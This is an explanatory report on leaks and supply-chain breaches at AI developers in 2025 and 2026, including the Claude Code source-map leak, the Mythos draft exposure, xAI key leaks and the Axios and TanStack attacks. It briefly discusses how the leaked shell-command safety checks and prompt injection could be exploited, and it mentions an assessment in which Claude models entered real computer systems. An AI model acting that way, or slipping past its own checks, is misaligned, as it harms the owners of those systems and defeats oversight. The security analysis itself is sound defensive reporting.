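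The published source also revealed unreleased features that were not in the compressed program. AkitaOnRails counted 44 feature flags for work that Anthropic had not yet shipped. One feature, KAIROS, was an assistant that would keep running in the background and act without waiting for a request. Another, ULTRAPLAN, would give a remote copy of Claude up to 30 minutes to plan a complex task. The developer who blogs as alex000kim (2026) thought revealing these plans did more harm than revealing the code, because Anthropic can rewrite its code but competitors will still know what it intends to build.

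Some of the plans would not have stayed secret for long anyway. The source code mentioned Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, sixteen days after the leak. Frequent releases make leaked product plans go out of date quickly, though designs for larger features such as KAIROS probably keep their value longer.

Competitors could also study Claude Code's harness, which Anthropic had chosen to keep closed. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and limits what it may do. How much this was worth to competitors is unclear. OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its own harness, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, but alex000kim argues that OpenAI and Google publish toolkits, which reveal less than the full workings of a flagship product.

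The exposure weakened two of Anthropic's defences against competitors:

- **Decoys for copycats.** A rival might record Claude Code's traffic and use it to train a model of its own. Anthropic's servers could add descriptions of fake tools to spoil that data. alex000kim estimated that someone determined to get around this would need about an hour with the source.
- **A check on outside apps.** Some third-party tools had used customers' flat-rate subscriptions to reach Claude, which was cheaper than paying for each use. Claude Code attached a code to its requests so that Anthropic's servers could recognise the official program. Developers worked out how to imitate it within a day. AkitaOnRails attributes this to the leak, although one of the developers said they had taken the method from the compiled program.

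The published code gave attackers a clearer view of the security checks. Claude Code runs every shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system, through 23 numbered checks before executing it. Someone who can read those checks can look for a harmful command that passes them all. InfoQ quoted another commenter who made a similar point about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Trend Micro lists both among longer-term risks but does not tie either to an actual attack.

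Trend Micro found that within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake copies of the code on GitHub, and some of their pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The downloads installed one program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that routes strangers' internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro checked 104 repositories with related names created in the week after the leak and confirmed that two distributed malware.

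The same campaign had been running since February under the names of more than 25 other products. Its operators would probably have used another lure if Claude Code had not been in the news, so the leak gave them publicity but did not create the threat. Trend Micro does not report the number of victims.

Anthropic says the release exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. Nolan reported that it did not expose model weights either, so nobody could use the leaked files to run Claude themselves. Ordinary users who kept using the official program faced little direct danger.

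### What caused the leak

Anthropic has confirmed few details about the cause. It attributed the leak to human error in packaging a release. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said there was a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated" (ITPro, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*). He did not publicly identify the step or explain what went wrong.

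The most detailed outside attempt to fill the gap is *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* by NodeSource, which sells tools for JavaScript developers. The table lists its claims alongside those from the other attempts.

| Explanation | Who gives it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made an error in packaging | Anthropic | Confirmed |
| A manual deployment step needed better automation | Cherny, in ITPro | Confirmed, but without details |
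| No rule kept source maps out of the package | Trend Micro, NodeSource | Plausible, but inferred |
| Bun makes source maps by default | InfoQ, Trend Micro | Bun's documentation contradicts it |
| A known bug in Bun produced the map | NodeSource | Bun's creator denies it |

A missing rule is a plausible explanation for the map ending up in the package, but whether an extra rule would have helped depends on how Anthropic had set the package up. Besides the "files" list, a project can have a file called *.npmignore*, which names what to leave out. According to npm, an *.npmignore* file at the top level of the package does not override the "files" list. If Anthropic's list already included the map or its folder, adding a line to that *.npmignore* file would not have kept the map out.

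The claim about Bun's default, which several accounts repeat, seems to be wrong. Bun's documentation gives the default for source maps as "none", and so did Bun's original announcement of the bundler. If Anthropic used the ordinary bundler, someone had probably asked for a source map. Adding the word *sourcemap* to the build command, with no further setting, is enough to produce a separate map file. The request may have been sensible, since Anthropic's engineers need maps to investigate crashes. The mistake would then have been to leave the map among the files for customers.

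The bug in NodeSource's theory is real. Bun could serve source maps to the public even when a developer had set it to production mode, which should have turned them off. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, replied that the bug affected Bun's web server, which Claude Code's build does not use. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not neutral, but the proposed fix supports his denial. *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) changes only the part of Bun that serves web pages, whereas Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

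The repair is still somewhat relevant to how Anthropic handles such problems. robobun proposed it on 11 March, and it had passed its tests by 18 March. An AI reviewer approved it and judged that it needed little scrutiny. On 23 March a user asked whether the review had stalled, and NodeSource found the bug still open after the Claude Code leak. A project Anthropic owns therefore left a known way of exposing source code unfixed for almost three weeks while a finished repair was available.

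Some people suspected sabotage because Anthropic had exposed draft announcements days earlier, but alex000kim thought this unlikely. In *The Claude Code Source Leak*, an online discussion, one participant suggested that staff might be under too much strain, and another thought the timing was a coincidence. Cherny's explanation doesn't depend on sabotage or strain. A manual step will sometimes go wrong, and a team that releases every day or two repeats it often.

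### The dispute over Anthropic's safeguards

Roy Paz of LayerX had criticised both a suspected shortcut and a lack of layered checks, which meant that "a single misconfiguration or misclick" could expose everything. Anthropic denied that anyone bypassed its safeguards, but this addresses only the suspected shortcut and not the criticism about layered checks.

The complaint about missing checks is harder to dismiss, because Cherny acknowledged that a manual step needed better automation, and no later check caught the result. However, the exposed code contains evidence of at least one release check. *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code* reports that the build searched its output for confidential words, such as the code names of unreleased models. Some of the animals in Claude Code's virtual pet feature shared names with secret models, so engineers disguised the names of all 18 species to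 avoid triggering the search.

The source map contained "Capybara", one of those secret names, in plain text. A search that included the map would probably have found the name and stopped the release. Perhaps the search skipped source maps, or someone added the map after the search ran. The second explanation would fit a mistake in a manual step, but Anthropic has not said whether either is right.

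Anthropic had another protection against the same kind of leak, a feature called "Undercover Mode" that told Claude not to mention code names or internal projects when employees used Claude Code on public projects. Both measures guarded against confidential words slipping into public text, but they would not necessarily have detected an entire file that did not belong in the package. Anthropic could therefore be right that nobody bypassed a safeguard, and Paz could also be right that the safeguards were inadequate.

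### The first exposure, in February 2025

Much less is publicly known about the earlier leak. Nolan reported that the exposed code showed how an early version of Claude Code worked and how it communicated with Anthropic's own systems. The company then withdrew both that version and the published code. NDTV, relying on another news outlet, attributed the leak to a source map and reported that Anthropic deleted it.

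Sources disagree on how many earlier releases were faulty. The technology site Noqta lists two from 2025, versions 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, and says that copies remained available after Anthropic removed the maps. InfoQ says the March 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind, while Axios and Nolan count it as the second. The counts may differ because some sources treat the two 2025 versions as one incident. If Noqta is right about the version numbers, the problem either lasted through several releases or came back within the same year.

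None of these accounts describes a permanent check that Anthropic added after the first leak in 2025. Anthropic may not have added one. If it did, the check did not stop a source map from reaching customers in 2026, possibly because engineers had broken it when they changed the build or because it did not cover the manual step.

Withdrawing a package does not fix the process that produced it. Engineers can remove the faulty version, delete the source map by hand, and publish a clean version, so the problem looks solved from the outside. But if the build still creates a map and nothing checks the finished package, the next release can include one again, with no visible fault to warn anyone.

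After the second leak, Cherny said the team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and had more on the way. This is better than only withdrawing the release, since an automated check can apply to every later one. But the statement is too brief for outsiders to tell whether the improvements include a check of the finished package, where the error appeared both times.

Anthropic had little time to put them in place. By 17 June the version number had reached 2.1.181, according to Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026). That allows for up to 93 further releases in eleven weeks. If each release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a source map and nothing else caught it, the chance of at least one more exposure across 93 releases would have been about 9%.

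## Drafts, databases and keys left open to the public

Five days before Claude Code's source code leaked, Anthropic learned that outsiders could read unpublished files from its website. The files were exposed because their storage system served them to anyone who requested them, not because of a faulty release. DeepSeek, xAI, Google and OpenAI have also left private material open to the public since the start of 2025.

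### Anthropic's unpublished website files

A content management system, or CMS, is the software in which staff write and store a website's pages, images and documents. Many such systems keep the storage separate from the website. When a visitor opens a page, a program fetches the text and pictures from storage and fits them into a page design. A setting determines whether anyone can read from the storage or only programs with a credential. Leaving it open is reasonable if the storage holds nothing private. But if open storage also holds unpublished work, anyone who queries it directly can get that work, even though the website doesn't show it.

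*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's storage was open to the public until 26 March 2026. Uploaded files were public unless marked private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, each found the material. Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it, and he counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. Anthropic restricted access on the day Fortune told the company about the problem.

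Many of the files were leftovers from old posts, such as banners and logos. Others were clearly internal, including an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave and a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies. The most newsworthy item was a draft launch post for an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, with headings and a publication date. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft introduced a tier of models called Capybara, larger and more expensive than Opus. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing such a model with early customers, so the company lost control over when the public heard of the model.

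Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had nothing to do with it. It described the material as early drafts that did not involve customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. The explanation is probably accurate but incomplete, because an open default and thousands of files made such an error likely eventually.

*How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a post on the technical blog iter.ca, gives a more detailed account, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Image addresses on Anthropic's website showed that the company used Sanity, a commercial CMS, and contained the project identifier, which anyone could use to query the storage. Anthropic's own servers fetched the content and sent visitors finished pages, so the website did not need this open access and nobody had an everyday reason to check the setting.

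The word "draft" may have added to the confusion. Sanity gives formal drafts an identifier containing a dot, and only people who are logged in can read documents with a dot in their identifier. The Mythos page's identifier, "featureMythos", had no dot, so someone had probably marked it as published inside the CMS, although no page on the website displayed it. Anthropic's staff would still have thought of it as a draft. The blogger found that the page dated from 13 March, so outsiders may have been able to read it for 13 days.

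Anthropic apparently deleted the page at first, but Sanity keeps old versions of documents, so the blogger could still read the text by requesting an earlier version. The blogger emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March, and the company replied nine minutes later. By the next morning Anthropic had turned off all access without a login, which it could have done at any time before the leak.

Uploaded files are even harder to withdraw than text. According to Sanity's *Asset visibility*, the network that delivers files may keep serving stored copies for up to 30 days after someone makes a file private. Sanity's *Keeping your data safe* adds that people can view images in a private collection without logging in. An administrator who makes a collection private could easily assume that its images are private too.

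### DeepSeek's open database

An exposure at DeepSeek that came to light in January 2025 was more serious because it included users' conversations. The security company Wiz had examined DeepSeek's defences from the outside as the Chinese developer was becoming famous. Its researchers first listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could reach. Most led to ordinary pages, such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation.

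The researchers then tried other ports, which are numbered channels through which a computer accepts different kinds of connection. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but Wiz found a database on ports 8123 and 9000 that required no password. A built-in web page let the researchers run commands, and a single command listed all the tables. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025, with chat histories and secret keys in plain text.

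An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server, depending on its configuration, but Wiz's researchers did not try this.

Wiz had trouble finding a contact at DeepSeek, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. DeepSeek never replied but closed the database within half an hour, by the same account. A Wiz representative told CTech that it took "less than an hour", while CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* reports that it happened "within hours". Wiz thought other people had probably seen the data before the database was closed.

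DeepSeek was growing fast at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reported that its app had reached the top of the app stores and that, in the week of Wiz's announcement, the company paused new sign-ups after a cyberattack. Wiz blamed the exposure on the rapid adoption of AI services without matching security.

The dates support this only weakly. The logs began on 6 January, weeks before the app's peak, but they do not show when the database became open to outsiders. DeepSeek may have made the mistake while it was still fairly obscure. But its sudden fame put many more people's chats at risk, and also attracted the researchers who found the problem. The surge added to the pressure on competitors too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would bring forward some releases in response.

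### How keys end up in public code

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use a service. A script that calls an AI model needs a key. The safe way is to keep the key in a separate store, but it is quicker to paste it into the script or a settings file in the same folder. If the developer later uploads that folder to a public repository on GitHub, the key goes with it and can be misused until its issuer revokes it. Deleting the file is not enough, because the repository's history may keep the old version and somebody may already have copied the key.

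xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two such leaks in 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that a member of xAI's technical staff had put a key on GitHub. It gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which had apparently learned from internal data at SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, had sent the employee an automated alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told GitGuardian to submit a report through xAI's reward programme for people who find security flaws, and the repository disappeared a few hours later.

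An automated scanner detected the leak at least 59 days before xAI removed the file. The alert went to the person who had made the mistake, and apparently nobody else at xAI knew about it.

In the second leak, on 13 July, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, who had previously worked for Musk's companies, uploaded a script containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key gave access to at least 52 models, one of them created four days before the leak. The employee's repository was gone by then, but the key still worked. The July article also describes the person behind the first leak as a worker at the same department, whereas the May article mentions only xAI.

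Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who drew attention to the first leak and examined the second, saw the repetition as a sign of "a broken security culture". Stricter rules for xAI's own staff might not have covered a government employee. But xAI controlled how many models a single key opened and how soon it expired, and it could have revoked the key as soon as it learned of the leak.

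### Surveys of leaked credentials

Leaks of this kind are very common. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code during 2025, up 34% on the year before. The number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 43%, so the number of leaked credentials per commit fell by about 6%. These figures suggest that the total rose because developers made more changes, not because they became more careless with each one.

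GitHub automatically blocks uploads that contain some common kinds of key, but keys from newer companies often get through because its tools do not yet recognise them. GitGuardian found about 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They included 113,000 for DeepSeek, most of which presumably belonged to its customers. GitGuardian also found that popular instructions for connecting AI models to outside tools often tell users to put keys directly into configuration files, which can lead to more leaks.

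GitGuardian also looked at commits that people wrote with Claude Code. In 2025, 3.2% of them contained a credential, against 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year these commits were about twice as long as others, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. Leaks in Claude Code commits peaked at 31 per 1,000 in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without the tool.

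Owners are slow to revoke leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and 64% still worked, so xAI's two-month delay was not unusual.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic, except for the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it covered. Wiz's researchers searched each repository's full history, deleted copies of repositories, and the logs of automated tests. They also searched the personal repositories of employees and outside contributors, where company keys sometimes end up.

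One of the companies with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find, which suggests that companies can prevent leaks even when they publish a lot of code. At one company that Wiz did not name, a leaked credential gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no answer.

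The 65% figure counts every company with at least one leak, so a company that leaked one forgotten key counts the same as one that leaked a hundred important ones. Wiz did not check a similar group of companies outside AI, so the survey cannot show that AI companies are worse than others. It also covers only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta. Both GitGuardian and Wiz sell products that find leaked credentials, and Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* shows that Wiz's tools are now marketed by Google, which competes with many companies on the list. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the two firms' explanations of the leaks, but less so about their claims that a given key worked.

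### Google's keys, OpenAI's shared chats and Grok apps

For over a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret and could appear in the public code of a web page. This advice was sound until Google let developers connect their software to its Gemini models, as Leon describes in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. If someone turned on Gemini in an existing project, the project's old Maps keys could start working for Gemini too, and Google did not warn the owner. A stranger could then copy a key from the web page, read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up the owner's bill.

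Leon works for Truffle Security, which also sells tools for finding leaked keys. The firm searched a large public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. One was on the website of a Google product and had been there since at least February 2023, before developers could connect to Gemini. Truffle used that key only to list the available models.

Truffle reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google answered that the keys were working as intended. It reversed its position on 2 December, after Truffle sent examples from Google's own websites, and by 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from using Gemini. In early February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause, and a new key still worked by default with every service turned on in its project.

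People who shared a ChatGPT conversation could tick an option that let search engines find it. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reported that the magazine Fast Company had found thousands of these conversations in Google's results, some with details that could help to identify the user. The option worked as OpenAI intended, and the company at first considered its label "sufficiently clear", but some users may have thought they were only creating a link for friends or family.

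OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) treats the episode as an example of how hard it is to present such choices well.

In November 2026 researchers found more than 35,000 apps made with xAI's Grok that anyone could open without logging in. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* that some exposed company files, patient records and employees' credentials. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (2026) blamed the default options. Many of the apps may have been meant to be public, so the total probably overstates the number of harmful exposures.

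### What the cases have in common

The table compares the best-documented cases. Most of the companies have not described their internal checks, so the third column gives a check that would probably have caught the problem.

| Case | Default | Missing check | Who noticed | How long it stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website files, March 2026 | Uploads public unless marked private | Querying the storage without a login | Paz and Pauwels | Up to 13 days for the Mythos draft; unknown for other files |
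| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Not reported | Scanning the company's own addresses for open ports | Wiz | Start unknown; closed within hours of the warning |
| xAI's first key, March to April 2025 | Key works until revoked | Sending alerts to the security team | GitGuardian | At least 59 days |
| xAI's second key, July 2025 | Key works until revoked | Revoking a key as soon as it leaks | GitGuardian | Still working a day later |
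| Google's keys, reported November 2025 | Key works with every service turned on in the project | Reviewing old keys before launching Gemini access | Truffle Security | Start unknown; Google began blocking keys within three weeks of the report |
| OpenAI's shared chats, summer 2025 | Private unless the user ticks an option | Testing whether users understood the option | Fast Company | Not reported |

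Outsiders reported the exposure in every case, partly because a company that finds its own open database has little reason to announce it. Still, the outsiders mostly used simple methods that the companies could have used themselves, and none had to get past a working defence.

The defaults differ more than the press coverage suggests. An open default contributed to the exposures at Anthropic and Google, but OpenAI's option was off until a user turned it on. The people who made the mistakes included website staff, a government employee, product designers and OpenAI's users, so training a company's engineers would have reached only some of them.

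A fast release played a clear part only at Google, where a new product changed what old keys could do. OpenAI's option was also new, and a longer trial might have revealed the misunderstanding. The Mythos draft was readable for up to 13 days and xAI's first key for about two months, which left plenty of time to notice them. Overworked staff may be less likely to recheck old settings or follow up on alerts, but the published accounts don't describe how busy these teams were.

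### How AI tools shorten the time to discovery

Finding files left open to the public used to take some skill and patience. To reach the Mythos draft, an outsider had to recognise the CMS, learn how to query it and sort through a large amount of material. AI coding tools can now do much of this work. According to Nolan's report on the exposed files, these tools can search public addresses automatically, write the necessary scripts and spot patterns in file names that a person might miss. The blogger at iter.ca asked Claude to try requests to Sanity's addresses, and Claude retrieved the content. The blogger already knew about the leak, so Claude did not discover it unaided.

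A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows why faster searching matters. Suppose outsiders take 100 days on average to find an open file, with the same chance of success each day. If the company corrects the mistake after a week, the chance that an outsider has found the file is about 7%. If AI tools cut the average to 10 days, the chance rises to about 50%. To return it to 7%, the company would have to correct the mistake within about 17 hours.

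How much AI tools help people find exposed material will depend on the kind of mistake. Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database within minutes in January 2025 using ordinary scanning, so AI tools could hardly have shortened that search much. They probably help more with material that is public but obscure, such as an unlinked draft or a key in a deleted copy of a repository.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI* that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. Some of those systems are open on purpose, and the total would rise as more companies adopted AI even if each company were as careful as before.

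Developers can use the same tools to look for their own mistakes. An AI agent without credentials could query a company's storage every hour and report anything a stranger should not be able to read. But the report has to go to someone with the authority to shut off access. GitGuardian's scanner found xAI's first key automatically, but the key kept working for another two months.

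## Risks that enter through outside software and suppliers

A developer can scan its own storage and revoke its own keys, but it also relies on software that outsiders maintain and on people who work for other companies. Between June 2025 and May 2026, at least six failures at these suppliers exposed or endangered material belonging to leading AI developers.

### How outsiders gain access

A dependency is outside software that a product or pipeline downloads and relies on. Installing a package takes a minute, while writing and testing the same functions could take weeks. A company in a hurry also rents build services, buys training data and hires contractors to test its models. Each arrangement gives outsiders some of the company's own access.

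| Outside help | How it saves time | Access it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Engineers reuse finished code | Often everything that the person or program installing it can reach |
| Build service | Tests and releases run automatically | Source code, and credentials for signing and publishing |
| Data or analytics supplier | The developer needs no department of its own | Customer details or training methods |
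| Contractor | Extra staff arrive quickly | An account on internal systems, sometimes with unreleased models |

Access through software packages is the easiest kind to overlook. A package can run code during installation, and it often brings in other packages. One install command may therefore give dozens of programs written by strangers the same access as the engineer who ran it. The newsletter article *TanStack NPM Compromise* argues that AI coding tools add to the problem by readily suggesting more packages. That is plausible, although an agent can also write a small function itself instead of installing a package.

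### The Axios package and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. It is unrelated to the news site of the same name. On 31 March 2026, the day Claude Code's source code leaked, hackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected updates to the library, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (Axios, 2026). Google has linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

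OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains how the attack reached the company. OpenAI signs its Mac apps with a certificate that only OpenAI should be able to use, so that a Mac can check who made a new app before opening it. It also submits the apps to Apple for an automatic check called notarization. On 31 March, an automated workflow used in the signing process, which ran on the build service GitHub Actions, downloaded and ran one of the infected versions of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for four products, including ChatGPT's desktop app and the coding tool Codex.

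OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration in the workflow, which used a floating tag. A floating tag is a label, such as "v2", that the software's owner can move to newer code at any time. A commit hash is safer. It is a long identifier calculated from the code and its history. Changing the code changes the identifier, so a workflow that names a particular hash always gets the same code.

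The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published too recently. CPO Magazine reports that the infected versions were available for three hours, so a minimum age of half a day would have kept them out. Floating tags and immediate updates are convenient because they bring in fixes and new features without anyone editing the workflow, but in this case they also brought in the infected version without anyone at OpenAI choosing it.

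An attacker with the certificate could have made a malicious app look like a genuine OpenAI app. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. The company also reviewed every notarization made with its old credentials and found nothing unexpected.

The company replaced the certificate anyway. A thief can copy a file without leaving a trace and wait months before using it, so the lack of evidence did not rule out theft. Replacing the certificate also caused limited, predictable disruption, since Mac users had to install an update, while a convincing fake of ChatGPT could have done much more harm.

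OpenAI did not cancel the old certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. Instead, it stopped new notarizations with that certificate, so Macs would block a fake app signed with it unless the user overrode the warning. Customers had until 8 May to update. Some people still had trouble. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported finding Codex in the bin and being unable to repair it. A member of Apple's support staff replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

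### TanStack and valid proof of origin

TanStack maintains free libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and npm credentials from computers that installed these versions, then used the npm credentials to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. VentureBeat reported that it spread within hours to more than 160 packages and to Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models.

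The attackers exploited a misconfigured TanStack setting for code changes proposed by outsiders to alter files that the release workflow later used. When the workflow ran their code, they could publish under its identity without a maintainer's password. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack later admitted it had been too careless and considered restricting proposals from outsiders.

*TanStack and the provenance gap* points out that TanStack otherwise followed the recommended practice. No person could publish its packages directly. An automated workflow proved its identity to npm, published each package and attached provenance, a signed record of which repository and workflow had produced the package. The malicious packages came from TanStack's repository and its usual workflow, so their provenance was valid.

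Provenance shows which pipeline built a piece of software. If an attacker takes over that pipeline, the malicious software it builds still passes a provenance check. HeroDevs, a software support company, wrote that a trusted pipeline's strongest trust signals "become camouflage" once attackers control it.

Catching the TanStack attack required someone to look at what the packages contained or did, but provenance is still worth having because it can expose a different kind of attack. When hackers take over a maintainer's account, as they did with Axios, and publish from their own computer, the release would normally lack the usual provenance record, and a customer's tools can reject it for that reason.

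An outside researcher noticed the attack on TanStack's npm packages within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack had no internal alarm and heard about it from a third party, devtake reports. Its maintainers marked the malicious versions as deprecated within the hour, but npm's rules kept them from removing packages that other packages depended on, and the malicious files stayed available for hours.

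### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

The malware reached OpenAI's code repositories through two employees' devices. It took credentials from repositories that also held certificates for signing OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no sign of misuse but replaced certificates again, and Mac users had to install another update by 12 June.

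After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started phasing in protections across the company, including a minimum release age for packages. The two affected devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

The two attacks were forty-one days apart. A large company cannot safely reconfigure every computer overnight, since a bad setting could stop its engineers from working. But devices that could reach signing certificates should have been among the first to be reconfigured, and OpenAI does not explain in its account how it decided the order. Keeping the certificates out of ordinary code repositories would also have limited the damage from an infected device.

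Speed therefore played a different part in each incident. In March, an automated workflow accepted a new package too quickly. By May, OpenAI had chosen a suitable remedy for that weakness but had been too slow to finish installing it.

### Suppliers that hold data

An attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to AI services, harmed Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk, cited in Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

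In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malware in LiteLLM. VentureBeat reported that the group got the credentials it needed in an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws. The infected versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have stolen up to four terabytes of data, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. The possible loss of Meta's training methods was especially sensitive because a supplier of training data may learn which skills a developer is trying to improve and how it judges the results, information that could help a competitor.

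The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that three months later Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Losing a major customer had evidently not deterred investors, which is a reason to doubt that the market alone will make suppliers more careful.

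In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, another of Meta's training suppliers, had left confidential project files for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document*, adds that outsiders could edit some of the files. Edit access is potentially worse than read access because a stranger could have altered the instructions that contractors followed. The discovery came weeks after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale.

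OpenAI's 2025 incident involved much less sensitive data. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the service that lets other companies connect their software to OpenAI's models. An attacker entered Mixpanel's systems and exported data that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker obtained no chats, passwords or API keys.

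Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI then dropped Mixpanel and expanded its security reviews of other suppliers. A developer can also reduce the risk by sharing less data with suppliers. For example, an analytics service can usually count visits to a page without receiving the visitor's name or email address.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

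Outside testers can introduce risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one partner built the tests that led to four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems. In April 2026, a contractor's access allowed people whom Anthropic had not approved to use one of its most closely guarded models.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but offered it to a small group of companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Several members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person, whose account was backed by screenshots and a live demonstration.

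*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a Slashdot post that excerpts a Bloomberg report, explains how a group gained access to Mythos. One member was allowed to use Anthropic's models for contract work evaluating them. The group learned the format of earlier models' online addresses from data stolen from Mercor, and used it to guess the address of Mythos. Members used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

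Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It had withdrawn the access by 28 April. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, cites reports that three people had gained access.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. Lindner said about 40 companies had access to Mythos, so thousands of people could probably use it. Although more users mean more chances of a leak, a shorter list of partner companies might not have stopped this group, because they came in through a contractor who tested models.

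Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, blamed the unauthorized access to Mythos on "a third-party contractor, predictable URL conventions, and shared credentials" in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The predictable address was probably the least important factor, because guessing a model's address shouldn't give access to an account without permission to use the model. If the source is right about the other unreleased models, the contractor's permissions were much too broad. Anthropic could have approved each contractor for particular models and a limited time.

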